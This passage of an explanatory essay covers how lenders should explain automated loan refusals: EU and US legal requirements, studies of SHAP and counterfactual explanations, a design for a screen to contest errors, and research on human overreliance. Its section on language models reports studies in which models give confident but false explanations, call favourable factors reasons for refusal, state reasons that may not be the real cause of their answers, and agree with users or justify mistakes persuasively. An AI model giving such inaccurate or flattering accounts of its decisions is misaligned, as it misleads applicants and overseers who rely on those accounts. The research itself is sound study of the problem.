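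The limit on queries is meant to protect privacy, since people can use the answers to reconstruct a model or infer sensitive information. The bank could reveal less by showing only "approve" or "refuse", which is all the applicant needs to ask for a review. It could also exempt corrections to her own record from the limit.

Huang and Grote concede other drawbacks. Well-off people are usually better able to game a model they understand. Companies may also object that they would have to reveal trade secrets, or explain more than they ever had to when people made the decisions. Huang and Grote leave open how much of this is worth accepting.

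Nobody has yet tested the whole arrangement with refused applicants. Who pays the case worker also matters, because one employed by the bank would have the same conflict of interest that the queries are meant to avoid.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where it permits such decisions, the person can usually ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the result. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to agencies whose scores largely determine what a lender does.

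The phrase "right to obtain an explanation" appears only in recital 71 of the GDPR, part of the regulation's non-binding introduction, and lawyers have long argued about whether the right exists. Article 15(1)(h) is a firmer basis for requesting an explanation because it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision and about its likely consequences for them.

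The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not easily understand either. If the company says the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

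The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. Our bank could follow the suggestion with its sentence about a debt of €6,000 and still leave both errors hidden. However, the applicant also has a right to see the data itself under Article 15 and to have mistakes corrected under Article 16. To meet the purpose of these rules, a screen therefore needs to show the recorded figures as well as the counterfactual.

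Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which EU countries must apply from 20 November 2026, is more specific about loans. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can ask for human intervention. That includes a clear explanation of the assessment (covering the logic and risks of the automated processing), a chance to give their own view, and a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. The directive also requires the lender to tell refused applicants how to contest the decision. It doesn't cover ordinary mortgages, so Aisha could not rely on it.

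Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. As Sovrano and colleagues summarise it, the organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those for credit scoring. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right can still help when a loan officer has the final say. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

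Its starting date is not entirely clear. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone many of the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the amended *Article 113*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply from 2 December 2027 for the group of systems that includes credit scoring.

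Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside those sections, so on that reading it already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that until December 2027 there is formally no high-risk system for the right to apply to. It is unclear from the dates which reading is correct, but the bank would gain little from waiting because the GDPR and the credit directive already require most of the same information.

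### What US law requires

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the notice must state the specific main reasons for the refusal or the applicant's right to request them. A statement that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to the name of the agency, a free copy of the report and a way to dispute mistakes in it.

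The government's sample form includes reasons such as length of employment, late payments to other lenders, and too much debt for the applicant's income. Our applicant would spot the error in a notice about late payments, because she knows she has never paid late. But a notice about too much debt would not reveal the other error, because she might well accept that the €12,000 she owes is too much. She would need to see the bank's figure of €20,000 to know that it was wrong.

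Colorado passed a broader law on AI in 2024. The original version required companies to give the main reasons for an unfavourable decision and the kinds and sources of data behind it. It also let people correct wrong data and appeal, with a human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers later postponed the law, so a lender with customers in Colorado should check the current statute and the attorney general's rules before relying on these requirements. The original version is still a good list of what a person needs to contest a decision.

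For our loan, these rules lead to the following items:

| Rule | What it gives the applicant | What the screen should include |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 16 | Her data, corrections to it, and an explanation of how the bank used it | All four recorded figures with their sources, their effect on the score, and the figures that would have changed the result |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human, a chance to give her view, and a way to contest | A named department, a box for her comments, and a button to ask for a review |
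| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | An explanation that includes risks, and a review of the decision | How often the model is wrong, what it doesn't take into account, and what the review covers |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The part the system played and the main elements of the decision | "The model's score decided your application. No employee changed the result." |
| US adverse-action rules | Specific reasons, and details of any credit agency | Each reason with its recorded figure, and a link to the agency |
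| Colorado's 2024 act, as first passed | Reasons, sources of data, correction and appeal | The same record and review button, if the current law still requires them |

### Whether technical explanations meet the legal aim

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), published a month before the judgment in C-203/22, reports what legal experts thought of the explanation methods. The researchers contacted about thirty specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews. Participants took the role of a legal consultant at a bank whose model had refused a loan. The researchers had trained the model, a random forest, on German credit data.

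Everyone saw a SHAP chart of how much each input mattered to the model overall. They also saw two of three explanations of the individual refusal: SHAP attributions, counterfactuals from a program called DiCE, and a pair of rules from a program called LORE. One rule described the refusal, and the other described what would have led to an approval.

| Explanation | Number of participants | Could the customer use it to contest the decision? | Could the customer use it to check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
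|---|---|---|---|
| Overall SHAP chart | 9 | No | No |
| SHAP attributions for the customer | 8 | Evenly split | No |
| Counterfactuals | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| Pair of rules | 4 | Evenly split between "no" and undecided | Opinions varied |

One participant liked the counterfactuals because customers could check that the bank had entered their data correctly. But the customer's data appeared next to all three explanations of the individual refusal, so customers could make this check without the counterfactuals. Another participant thought the counterfactuals would please customers by showing them how to improve their chances, but couldn't see how anyone would use them to assess the risk of discrimination. Huang and Grote make much the same distinction between recourse and contesting.

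Many participants also found the explanations hard to understand, even though they were specialists. They recommended plain text instead of, or alongside, the charts. One pointed out that customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation, since it would at least show them where to ask further questions.

In half the cases, the model had wrongly rated the customer as high-risk, but the experts' answers hardly differed between right and wrong refusals. One expert wrote that they needed to know how the model worked, whatever the outcome. This suggests that the explanations did little to help anyone tell a wrong refusal from a right one, although the study didn't test that directly.

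In the questionnaire, the experts saw no conflict between the interests of bank and customer, but some of those interviewed did. The setting probably encouraged the questionnaire answer, because participants were answering as the bank's consultants and the researchers had assumed that the bank's explanations were honest. With so few participants, the numbers in the table should be read as informed opinion rather than as proof of how well the methods work. State and colleagues do not conclude that any of the methods complies with the GDPR, but they found that the experts judged compliance largely by whether a person could use the explanation to exercise their rights.

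Two papers from 2026 describe a similar gap. Sovrano and colleagues observe that researchers often define explanations narrowly, as accounts of an algorithm, while explanations in law are meant to support accountability, human control and people's rights. They rate how well each explanation method's properties fit the AI Act, but don't conclude that the methods fail. In their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must be faithful, stable and short, but doesn't have to cover everything that influenced the model.

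On a scale from 0 to 1, SHAP scores 0.80 for Article 86. Anchors scores 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to choose rules, scores 0.67. The same formula gives DiCE 0.67, so the scores hardly separate these three methods. Sovrano and his co-authors warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance.

The larger problem for our applicant is that none of the properties concerns whether the inputs were correct. SHAP would explain her score of −1.4 perfectly faithfully, even though the score was based on what was effectively someone else's debt figure and a payment wrongly recorded as missed.

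Huang and Grote go further than Sovrano and colleagues. They argue that counterfactual explanations are unlikely to be enough without support from people and institutions, and they warn against treating them as an easy solution. The loan example supports their view, because the applicant most needs a list of four figures and someone at the bank who can correct them.

### A screen for challenging the refusal

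The cheapest place to catch the error is before the decision. The bank can show the applicant all four figures when she applies and ask her to confirm them. Some people will press "confirm" without reading, so the figures should appear again with the refusal. They are short enough to fit in the text message:

> The model refused your application. We used these figures: debt €20,000, income €40,000, two years in your current job, one missed payment. If any of them is wrong, tell us before you plan any changes.

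The full page can then help her correct the record and see whether the corrections matter. The sources and dates below are invented.

A lender's interface can help a rejected applicant challenge the decision by showing each figure the model used, its source, and a space for a correction. For example, it might list a debt of €20,000 (credit agency, 31 March), an income of €40,000 (payslip, 30 September), two years in the current job (application) and one missed payment (the lender's own records, 14 May). The applicant might correct the debt to €12,000 and the missed payments to zero. The interface should ask for all corrections before recalculating, because two small errors can matter together even if neither matters alone. It should then show the result with the corrected figures, which in this example is that the model would have approved the applicant. The applicant should also be able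 to send evidence, such as a recent loan statement, to an employee in the lending department who will check it and can change the decision. The same review should let applicants raise anything the model does not take into account or explain why they think the decision was unfair.

The bank shouldn't approve the loan automatically based on the recalculated result, because anyone could type in a smaller debt. The applicant can use the result to request a review, and the bank can reverse its decision if her loan statement supports the correction. If she can't recalculate because the bank limits access to the model, she should still be able to dispute a figure.

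The reviewer needs to see the original figures, the corrections and the applicant's comments side by side. An employee who reruns the model on the old record will get −1.4 again and confirm the mistake. The reviewer also needs the authority to override the score, because otherwise no one can consider an argument like the one about her civil service job.

If the bank rejects the challenge, its reply should address what she disputed. For example, if it says "We checked with the credit agency, and your debt on the day you applied was €20,000", she can check that against her own statements. She can't do that if the bank only repeats that a debt of €6,000 would have been enough.

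## When a language model writes the explanation

The legal experts in the study by State and colleagues asked for plain text to replace or accompany the charts they were shown. A large language model (LLM) can write that text in seconds. An LLM is a program trained on huge amounts of text, and it writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

How far to believe a language model's explanation depends on whether the model also made the decision. If a bank's formula makes the decision and the language model only describes the result, anyone can compare the description with the formula's numbers. If the language model makes the decision itself, there are no such numbers to compare its stated reason with.

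### Putting another model's numbers into words

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested how accurately language models describe attributions. They trained prediction models on four public datasets, including German loan applications from the 1970s, and calculated SHAP attributions for 100 unfavourable decisions from each. Five language models then explained every decision in up to 250 words, using the three inputs with the largest attributions. The table shows how often the explanations gave the right figures, said correctly whether an input had helped or hurt, and put the inputs in the right order.

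| Language model | Right figures | Right direction | Right order | Right direction, German loans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |

In 86% of the errors about direction, the text presented a factor in the person's favour as a reason for the bad result. The researchers call this a "plausible falsehood". In the German data, for instance, having no checking account counted in the applicants' favour, and GPT-4o mini never described this counterintuitive effect correctly.

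The same thing could easily happen at our bank. Suppose a refused applicant has been in her job for six years, one year longer than the average approved applicant. Compared with that average, her time in the job adds 0.2 points to her score, but a language model explaining the refusal might write that "only six years in your current job" counted against her.

When one prediction model forecast that a student would fail, the three largest attributions all pointed towards passing in a third of cases, so they did not explain the forecast. Two of the language models then described strengths as risks, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

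An earlier experiment by Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, suggests why. They altered the SHAP tables before giving them to language models, and the models most often made errors about the number of classes a student had failed. The models seemed to be correcting statements that looked unreasonable. These errors are worse than their number suggests, because they are most likely where the scoring model does something odd, and a person contesting a decision needs to know about that.

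Newer language models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the small models did worst here, and a bank may prefer a small model that it can run on its own computers to avoid sending customers' data to another company.

The texts also differed by race. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could see the race of law school applicants, it told 38% of the non-white applicants and 12% of the white ones that gender and race had played no part in the decision. Because the length was capped, these disclaimers left less room for other information, and the texts for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the inputs outside the top three, compared with 28.0% when the model couldn't see their race. The bank should therefore keep details such as race out of the instructions it gives the language model. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that this removes most differences of this kind but does not reduce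 the plausible falsehoods.

### Checking the text against the numbers

Imagine that the bank gives a language model our first applicant's attributions, measured against the average approved applicant, and gets this back:

> Your income of €40,000 counted most against you. Your two missed payments also lowered your score, because they suggest you have trouble managing money. Your two years in your current job counted in your favour.

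It reads smoothly, and almost everything in it is wrong.

| What the text says | What the bank's numbers show | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Income counted most | Debt took off 1.0 points, income 0.9 | Order |
| Two missed payments | One missed payment | Figure |
| Two years in the job helped | They took off 0.6 points | Direction |
| Nothing about debt | Debt had the largest effect | Omission |
| Missed payments suggest trouble managing money | Nothing about why missed payments count | Invented reason |

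A program can find the first four errors. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, had one language model list the order, direction and value that each text gave for every input. A simple rule compared the list with the SHAP table. The language model that wrote the text then received a message such as "this input has the wrong direction" and tried again. With the best combination of language model and design, three rounds cut the number of texts with errors by 90%.

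The checker can also misread a text. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 texts by hand and found that the language model they used for this step had read 94 of them entirely correctly. The model had no access to the right answers while reading, which is a sensible precaution because they might have biased its reading.

If a text still fails after the last round, the bank should never show it to the applicant, but can show her the table instead. The invented reason needs a separate rule, for example that the text may include a reason why an input matters only if the bank's staff wrote it. This kind of comparison can't detect mistakes in the bank's own record, such as the wrong debt figure.

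With four inputs, the bank can avoid most of this work by writing the sentences once and having ordinary software fill in the numbers. A language model is more useful for interpreting what the applicant types.

### Sorting the question and calling the right method

*MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) explains a model's output in three steps. First, a language model turns the user's question into a form that a program can use. If someone asks why a woman aged 60 with a body mass index (BMI) of 28 has a higher risk of diabetes, the language model should extract her age, her BMI and the type of explanation needed. The system then looks up which method provides that type of explanation, such as SHAP or a program that generates counterfactuals, and runs it. Finally, another language model turns the result into text.

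With this approach, users wouldn't need to know which technique answers their question, but each step can fail. The first step scored 59% for how well it translated questions. The generated text scored 25% for faithfulness to the material it summarised. The 70% faithfulness mentioned in the paper's summary refers to the SHAP attributions.

In one worked example, someone asks about a 55-year-old man with a BMI of 18. The answer says that no one in the data fully matches him, gives some averages, and adds two rules that assign "label = 0" to a BMI of up to 32.25 and "label = 1" to one above 37.05. It doesn't explain what the labels mean. It also omits the most important fact for this man, that everyone in the dataset was a woman.

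Twenty university students and researchers who work with AI rated the system's explanations. Chari and colleagues report that over 90% said the system helped them build trust in the AI. But only a third were confident that the system worked well, and a third liked using it for decisions, even though the scoring counted neutral answers as positive. These ratings don't show how patients would respond to the system.

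In a larger study, *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts about models, including a SHAP chart and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, once alone and once with text by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised people's ratings of how well they understood the model from 3.61 to 3.96, and their trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. The gains were largest for people who had rarely used explanation tools. However, 59% of the sample said they used such tools at least weekly, so they were not typical of groups such as loan applicants.

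The trust result is hard to interpret because the researchers had told the language model to mention any improvements in accuracy. Its text about the circuit board therefore also said that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which might make anyone trust the system more, whether or not they could read the heatmap.

Neither study tested whether people understood the model correctly, noticed when a text was wrong, or rejected a wrong prediction. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have given people only an illusion of understanding. People would probably have rated the wrong paragraph about our applicant highly too.

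### When a language model explains its own answer

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application and its covering letter, then answers "approve" or "refuse". When asked for a reason, the model writes, "Your debt is high compared with your income."

The language model could have produced this explanation whether or not the debt affected its answer, because lenders often give debt as a reason and its training text includes many sentences like this one. The answer may instead have depended on a remark in the letter about parental leave.

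*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives three grounds for doubting the reasons a language model gives for its own answers. The model produces a reason the same way it produces any other text, without access to a record of how it reached the answer. Asking for a reason can also change the answer, so the explained decision may not be the one the model would otherwise have made. And language models tend to agree with people and to write coherent justifications even for mistakes.

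### What tests of stated reasons have found

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), language models classified financial data much like that in a loan application and stated whether each input had a positive or negative effect. They sometimes called an effect positive when the measured effect was strongly negative. They seemed to rely on what the input's name usually suggests. Asking for a written rationale helped only a little, raising agreement with the measured effects from 50.0% to 57.2% for one model.

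Another test is to add the information a language model says was missing and see whether its choice changes. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small language models choose between candidates, such as films, from short profiles, and also name one they had ruled out and say what its profile lacked. One model ruled out a film, saying its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of about the same length didn't change its choice.

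That reason seemed to matter, but the overall results were mixed. With three models and four candidates, the missing fact changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence did. The difference was not statistically significant with six candidates or with three other models. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile already contained the supposedly missing information.

Two other studies are more encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a language model's explanation of one answer helps other language models predict what that model will do in similar cases. The explanations helped for every model tested, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked language models to edit a text so that their own answer to it would change, then checked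 whether the answer changed. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points for each doubling in model size.

These results are more compatible with the others than they may seem. A reason can contain useful information about a model's habits and still be wrong about a particular refusal, and correcting a third of the wrong predictions leaves two-thirds of them wrong. A bank also can't rely on model size alone, because *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no clear benefit from larger models beyond a modest level of ability.

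Herrewijnen and colleagues think that tests which change the input are unreliable for language models. The same input can lead to different answers, removing a comma can change the result, and a model may still judge the mood of a text after every emotional word has been removed. These are good reasons to repeat each test and include irrelevant changes, as Rastogi did, but they don't make an explanation that hasn't been tested more believable.

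Showing people the reasoning that many language models write before they answer may give them an incomplete explanation. Rastogi cites experiments in which the written reasoning left out something that had influenced the answer.

### Showing the evidence

If a stated reason may be wrong, an interface can give people material to judge the answer themselves. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would use that material. Each of 208 participants saw eight factual claims, such as one that windmills never generate as much energy as it takes to build them. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and half the verdicts were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

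One group got a written explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of what made the model more or less certain, and a third got only a sentence restating the verdict and percentage. Everyone could open the model's two source documents in the same window.

Participants said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions and the AI's explanation in 51.8%. The second figure includes the group that got no real explanation. In the other two groups, people said they had used the explanation in about 60% of decisions. Those who got an explanation of the verdict still reported using the documents more often, but for those who got an explanation of the certainty, the difference was not significant. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that only linked to sources, between 10% and 28% of people clicked the links.

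Participants accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to either rate. But they read less when given a written explanation. In the two groups that had one, 55% and 57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% of people without one. A written explanation may therefore save people time or lead them to stop checking too early.

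The researchers edited the explanations so that they referred to the documents, which a real product can't do for every answer. They also told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Since everyone had access to the documents, the study doesn't show how much worse people would have done without them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reprints the study as a chapter, so the same figures there are not a second result.

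If a language model's explanation to a loan officer states that an applicant's income is unstable, the interface should have the payslips on the same screen, open or one click away. Documents show whether a statement is true, but not why the model gave its answer. That is often enough for someone checking a fact, but not for a refused applicant, because the payslips can all be correct without showing what led to the refusal.

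### Changing the prompt

To find out what led to the refusal, the bank can change what the language model reads and see what happens. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, adapt counterfactual explanations to language models in this way. The prompt is everything the model is given to read, and their method looks for the parts of it that lead to a certain kind of output. They had to solve four problems:

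- A language model produces a whole text instead of a single decision. A second program therefore classifies the text, for example as toxic or not.
- A prompt is running text, not a list of inputs. The developer has to choose what to remove, such as words, sentences or whole documents.
- Something has to take the place of the removed part. They mostly use underscores, which tell the model that something was there.
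- The same prompt can lead to different outputs. The method therefore compares how likely an output is before and after the change.

Our bank could run the language model 50 times on the applicant's full letter and 50 times with one sentence hidden (the results here are invented):

| What the language model reads | Refusals in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| The full application and letter | 45 |
| The same, without the amount of her debt | 43 |
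| The same, without the sentence about parental leave | 12 |

The stated reason was the applicant's debt, but hiding the debt hardly changes the result. Hiding her sentence about parental leave does, and she could use that to challenge the decision. The bank could tell her: "The system refused your application in 45 of 50 runs with your sentence about parental leave, and in 12 without it."

This method takes a lot of computing. Testing ten sentences one at a time, along with the original, takes 550 runs, and testing every pair takes another 2,250. The method can also miss a cause if the letter mentions the leave twice and the bank hides only one mention. Goethals and colleagues demonstrate it on political leaning, toxicity and sentiment, and suggest it mainly to developers who want to prevent unwanted output. A bank would have to test for itself whether applicants understand the result.

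The table also shows a more basic problem, which is that the model can give different answers to the same application. If the bank had run the model only once, the applicant would have had a one in ten chance of approval, and she could not have learned this from an explanation of that single answer.

### Saying how certain the answer is

An interface should show how certain an answer is, but it shouldn't rely on the language model's own description of its certainty. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tested statements such as "I'm uncertain", which seem to describe a model's internal state. These statements shifted when the situation was worded differently, even though the model's functioning hadn't changed.

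The percentages in the fact-checking study were instead calculated from the probabilities the language model gave to the words "True" and "False". People were more likely to follow the verdict when the percentage was high (63%) than when it was low (47%). Explaining the percentage in words was less successful, as some participants found these explanations contradictory. One explanation listed a passage that raised the model's certainty and two that lowered it.

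A bank can report how often repeated runs agree. It should call this "consistency", because a language model that refuses the same applicant 50 times out of 50 may be wrong every time.

### Convincing or faithful

Researchers disagree about whether an interface should show a language model's own reasons when nobody can confirm that they are faithful. Sun separates three qualities that researchers in this dispute often mix up: whether an explanation is faithful, whether people find it understandable and coherent, and whether it helps them do what they want to do.

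Herrewijnen and colleagues want more attention paid to the third. They accept that the reasons are "questionably faithful" and that acting on an unfaithful explanation isn't safe. But they point out that the most faithful explanations are often the hardest for non-experts to follow, and they propose treating a language model's reasons as arguments for a person to weigh. A doctor could see the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, judge each argument by the patient's facts regardless of its source, and then decide.

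The case against having a language model write the explanation is that people are easily persuaded by a good argument for a wrong answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves cite studies in which people found a language model's explanations persuasive even when its prediction was incorrect. Sun adds that an unfaithful explanation can hide how a model fails.

Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear whether the text makes a claim about the applicant or about the decision. "Her debt is half her income" is about the applicant, and a loan officer can check it. "We refused your application because of your debt" is about the decision. If it is false, she may pay off €14,000 for nothing and never learn that her parental leave counted against her, even though the explanation was clear and she found it convincing.

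The loan officer can therefore see a language model's arguments, provided that they cover both sides and carry a label:

> **For approval:** She has a regular income of €40,000 and has been in her job for two years.
>
> **Against approval:** Her debt is half her income, and she has missed one payment.
>
> A language model wrote these arguments. They may not be the reasons for its recommendation.

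The bank should give the applicant only reasons it has tested. No current test can completely prove that a language model's explanation is faithful, so requiring such proof would rule out almost everything the model could tell her. That is a reason not to let a language model make the lending decision, rather than to lower the standard. If the bank uses the formula instead, it can calculate every reason it gives her.

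## Testing whether the explanation works

Even if every reason on the screen is true, applicants may misread the reasons or not read them at all. The bank can only find out by testing the screen on people. Researchers seldom test their own explanation methods this way. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database, but could identify only 128 (0.7%) that had tested an explanation on people (*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*).

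The true share is probably higher, because they checked only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and their search terms omitted the common phrase "user study". They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which one in five involved users in the evaluation. However, 109 of the 253 papers had no test with people, and some of the tests they did find were weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and many tests either involved asking participants little more than whether they found the method explainable or compared it with an obviously bad alternative.

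### Six things to measure

| Measure | What the bank would do | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ask how satisfied people are with the explanation | People don't find it annoying or useless | Whether they understood it |
| Felt understanding | Ask how well people think they understand the refusal | People feel informed | Whether they are right |
| Prediction test | Ask whether the model would approve other applicants | People know something about how the model behaves | Whether they learned it from the explanation, and whether they can use it |
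| Finding an error | Put one wrong figure in the record | People can spot a reason to contest the decision | Whether they understand the model |
| Choosing an effective action | Ask which of several plans would lead to an approval | People can use the explanation to plan | Whether they could carry out the plan |
| Following advice only when it is right | Compare loan officers' decisions with and without the explanation | The explanation improves decisions | Which part of it helped |

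The prediction test is popular because it is easy to score, but it makes people study the explanation more closely than they would at work. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, warn that such tests are likely to give more optimistic results than real decisions do.

The last measure applies to advice users, who may follow the model's output when it is wrong (overreliance) or reject it when it is right (underreliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and argues that trust ratings can't replace measures of reliance. A loan officer may distrust a model she has to follow, or trust one because it usually agrees with her.

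Counting how often people agree with the model isn't enough either, because an officer who accepts a wrong score may have made the same mistake before she saw it. Most of the experiments in the review therefore had people decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. This makes it possible to calculate two shares:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches to the right answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

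relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps the right answer / cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 applications and an officer always follows it. She also gets 80 right. Her relative AI reliance is 100%, but her relative self-reliance is 0%, so the bank gains nothing from having her check the score.

### Why people like explanations that don't help them

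People tend to overestimate how well they understand things, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes experiments by Rozenblit and Keil in which participants felt they knew how things like bicycles and zips worked, but became much less confident when they had to explain them in detail. In a later experiment by Chromik and colleagues, people felt they understood a model after reading explanations of it but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases.

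*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) cites research in which people became overconfident after reading explanations that contained no useful information. A bank could easily write such an explanation by accident. "We refused your application because our model assessed your details and your score was too low" sounds like a reason, but it tells the applicant nothing beyond the refusal.

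Adding more material may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving understanding or performance, according to *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021). People new to AI seem to be at greater risk, since *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* cites a study in which they benefited less from explanations than experts did but were more likely to be satisfied without good reason. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested written explanations from a system that answers questions about pictures, and found that people struggled to use them to work out what the system could and couldn't do.

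Low ratings are still worth knowing about, because an applicant who finds a letter incomprehensible will probably stop reading it.

### Early experiments on overreliance

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether explanations help people notice when a model's advice is wrong, as many researchers had hoped. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two or eight facts about each flat.

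People who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's output. But for ordinary flats, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model and couldn't see its formula. The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed where the error came from.

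In the third experiment, participants priced all the flats themselves before they learned about the model, and the two groups then corrected the price about equally. In the fourth, people with the formula again did worse, unless they saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers suspect that people with the formula had too many numbers to take in and overlooked the odd flat. A loan officer could likewise study four contributions and miss that a 20-year-old applicant is listed as having held the same job for 25 years. The interface should therefore flag unusual entries.

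In other early experiments that seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, the models were more accurate than the people using them, as Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Anything that made people agree with the model more often would have raised their scores, and the model alone would have scored even higher.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model did about equally well: judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answering questions from a law school entrance exam. For the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the model also highlighted the words behind its answer, accuracy was 88%.

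Across the three tasks, with 1,626 participants, explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy compared with showing the model's confidence. On beer reviews and exam questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews did not show this pattern, perhaps because most people could already spot the model's mistakes. Explanations written by a human expert did no better overall, so poor wording is unlikely to be the whole problem.

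### Making people think, and making checks easy

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried to reduce overreliance by making people think before they saw an AI's advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

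| When the AI was wrong | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Participants had to decide, wait or click first | 27% | 48% |

Making people think first helped when the AI was wrong, but they still did worse on those meals than people without any AI. Over all the meals, they did about as well as people who saw the suggestion immediately. Participants also tended to do best on the AI's mistakes when they used the versions they liked and trusted least, so a bank that chose a design by asking users which they preferred could pick the wrong one.

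Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from getting it right, so an explanation should help if it makes checking much easier. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in smaller ones, where people could find the exit themselves fairly easily. Overreliance was also higher when the AI described its route in words ("left, up, right") than when it highlighted it, since the words took more work to follow.

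This result is encouraging, but it may not apply to loans. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route could see the mistake. If a loan model refuses someone who would have repaid, its list of contributions looks no different from the list for a correct refusal. The officer can still check the model's figures against the applicant's documents if both are on the same screen.

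### Newer studies

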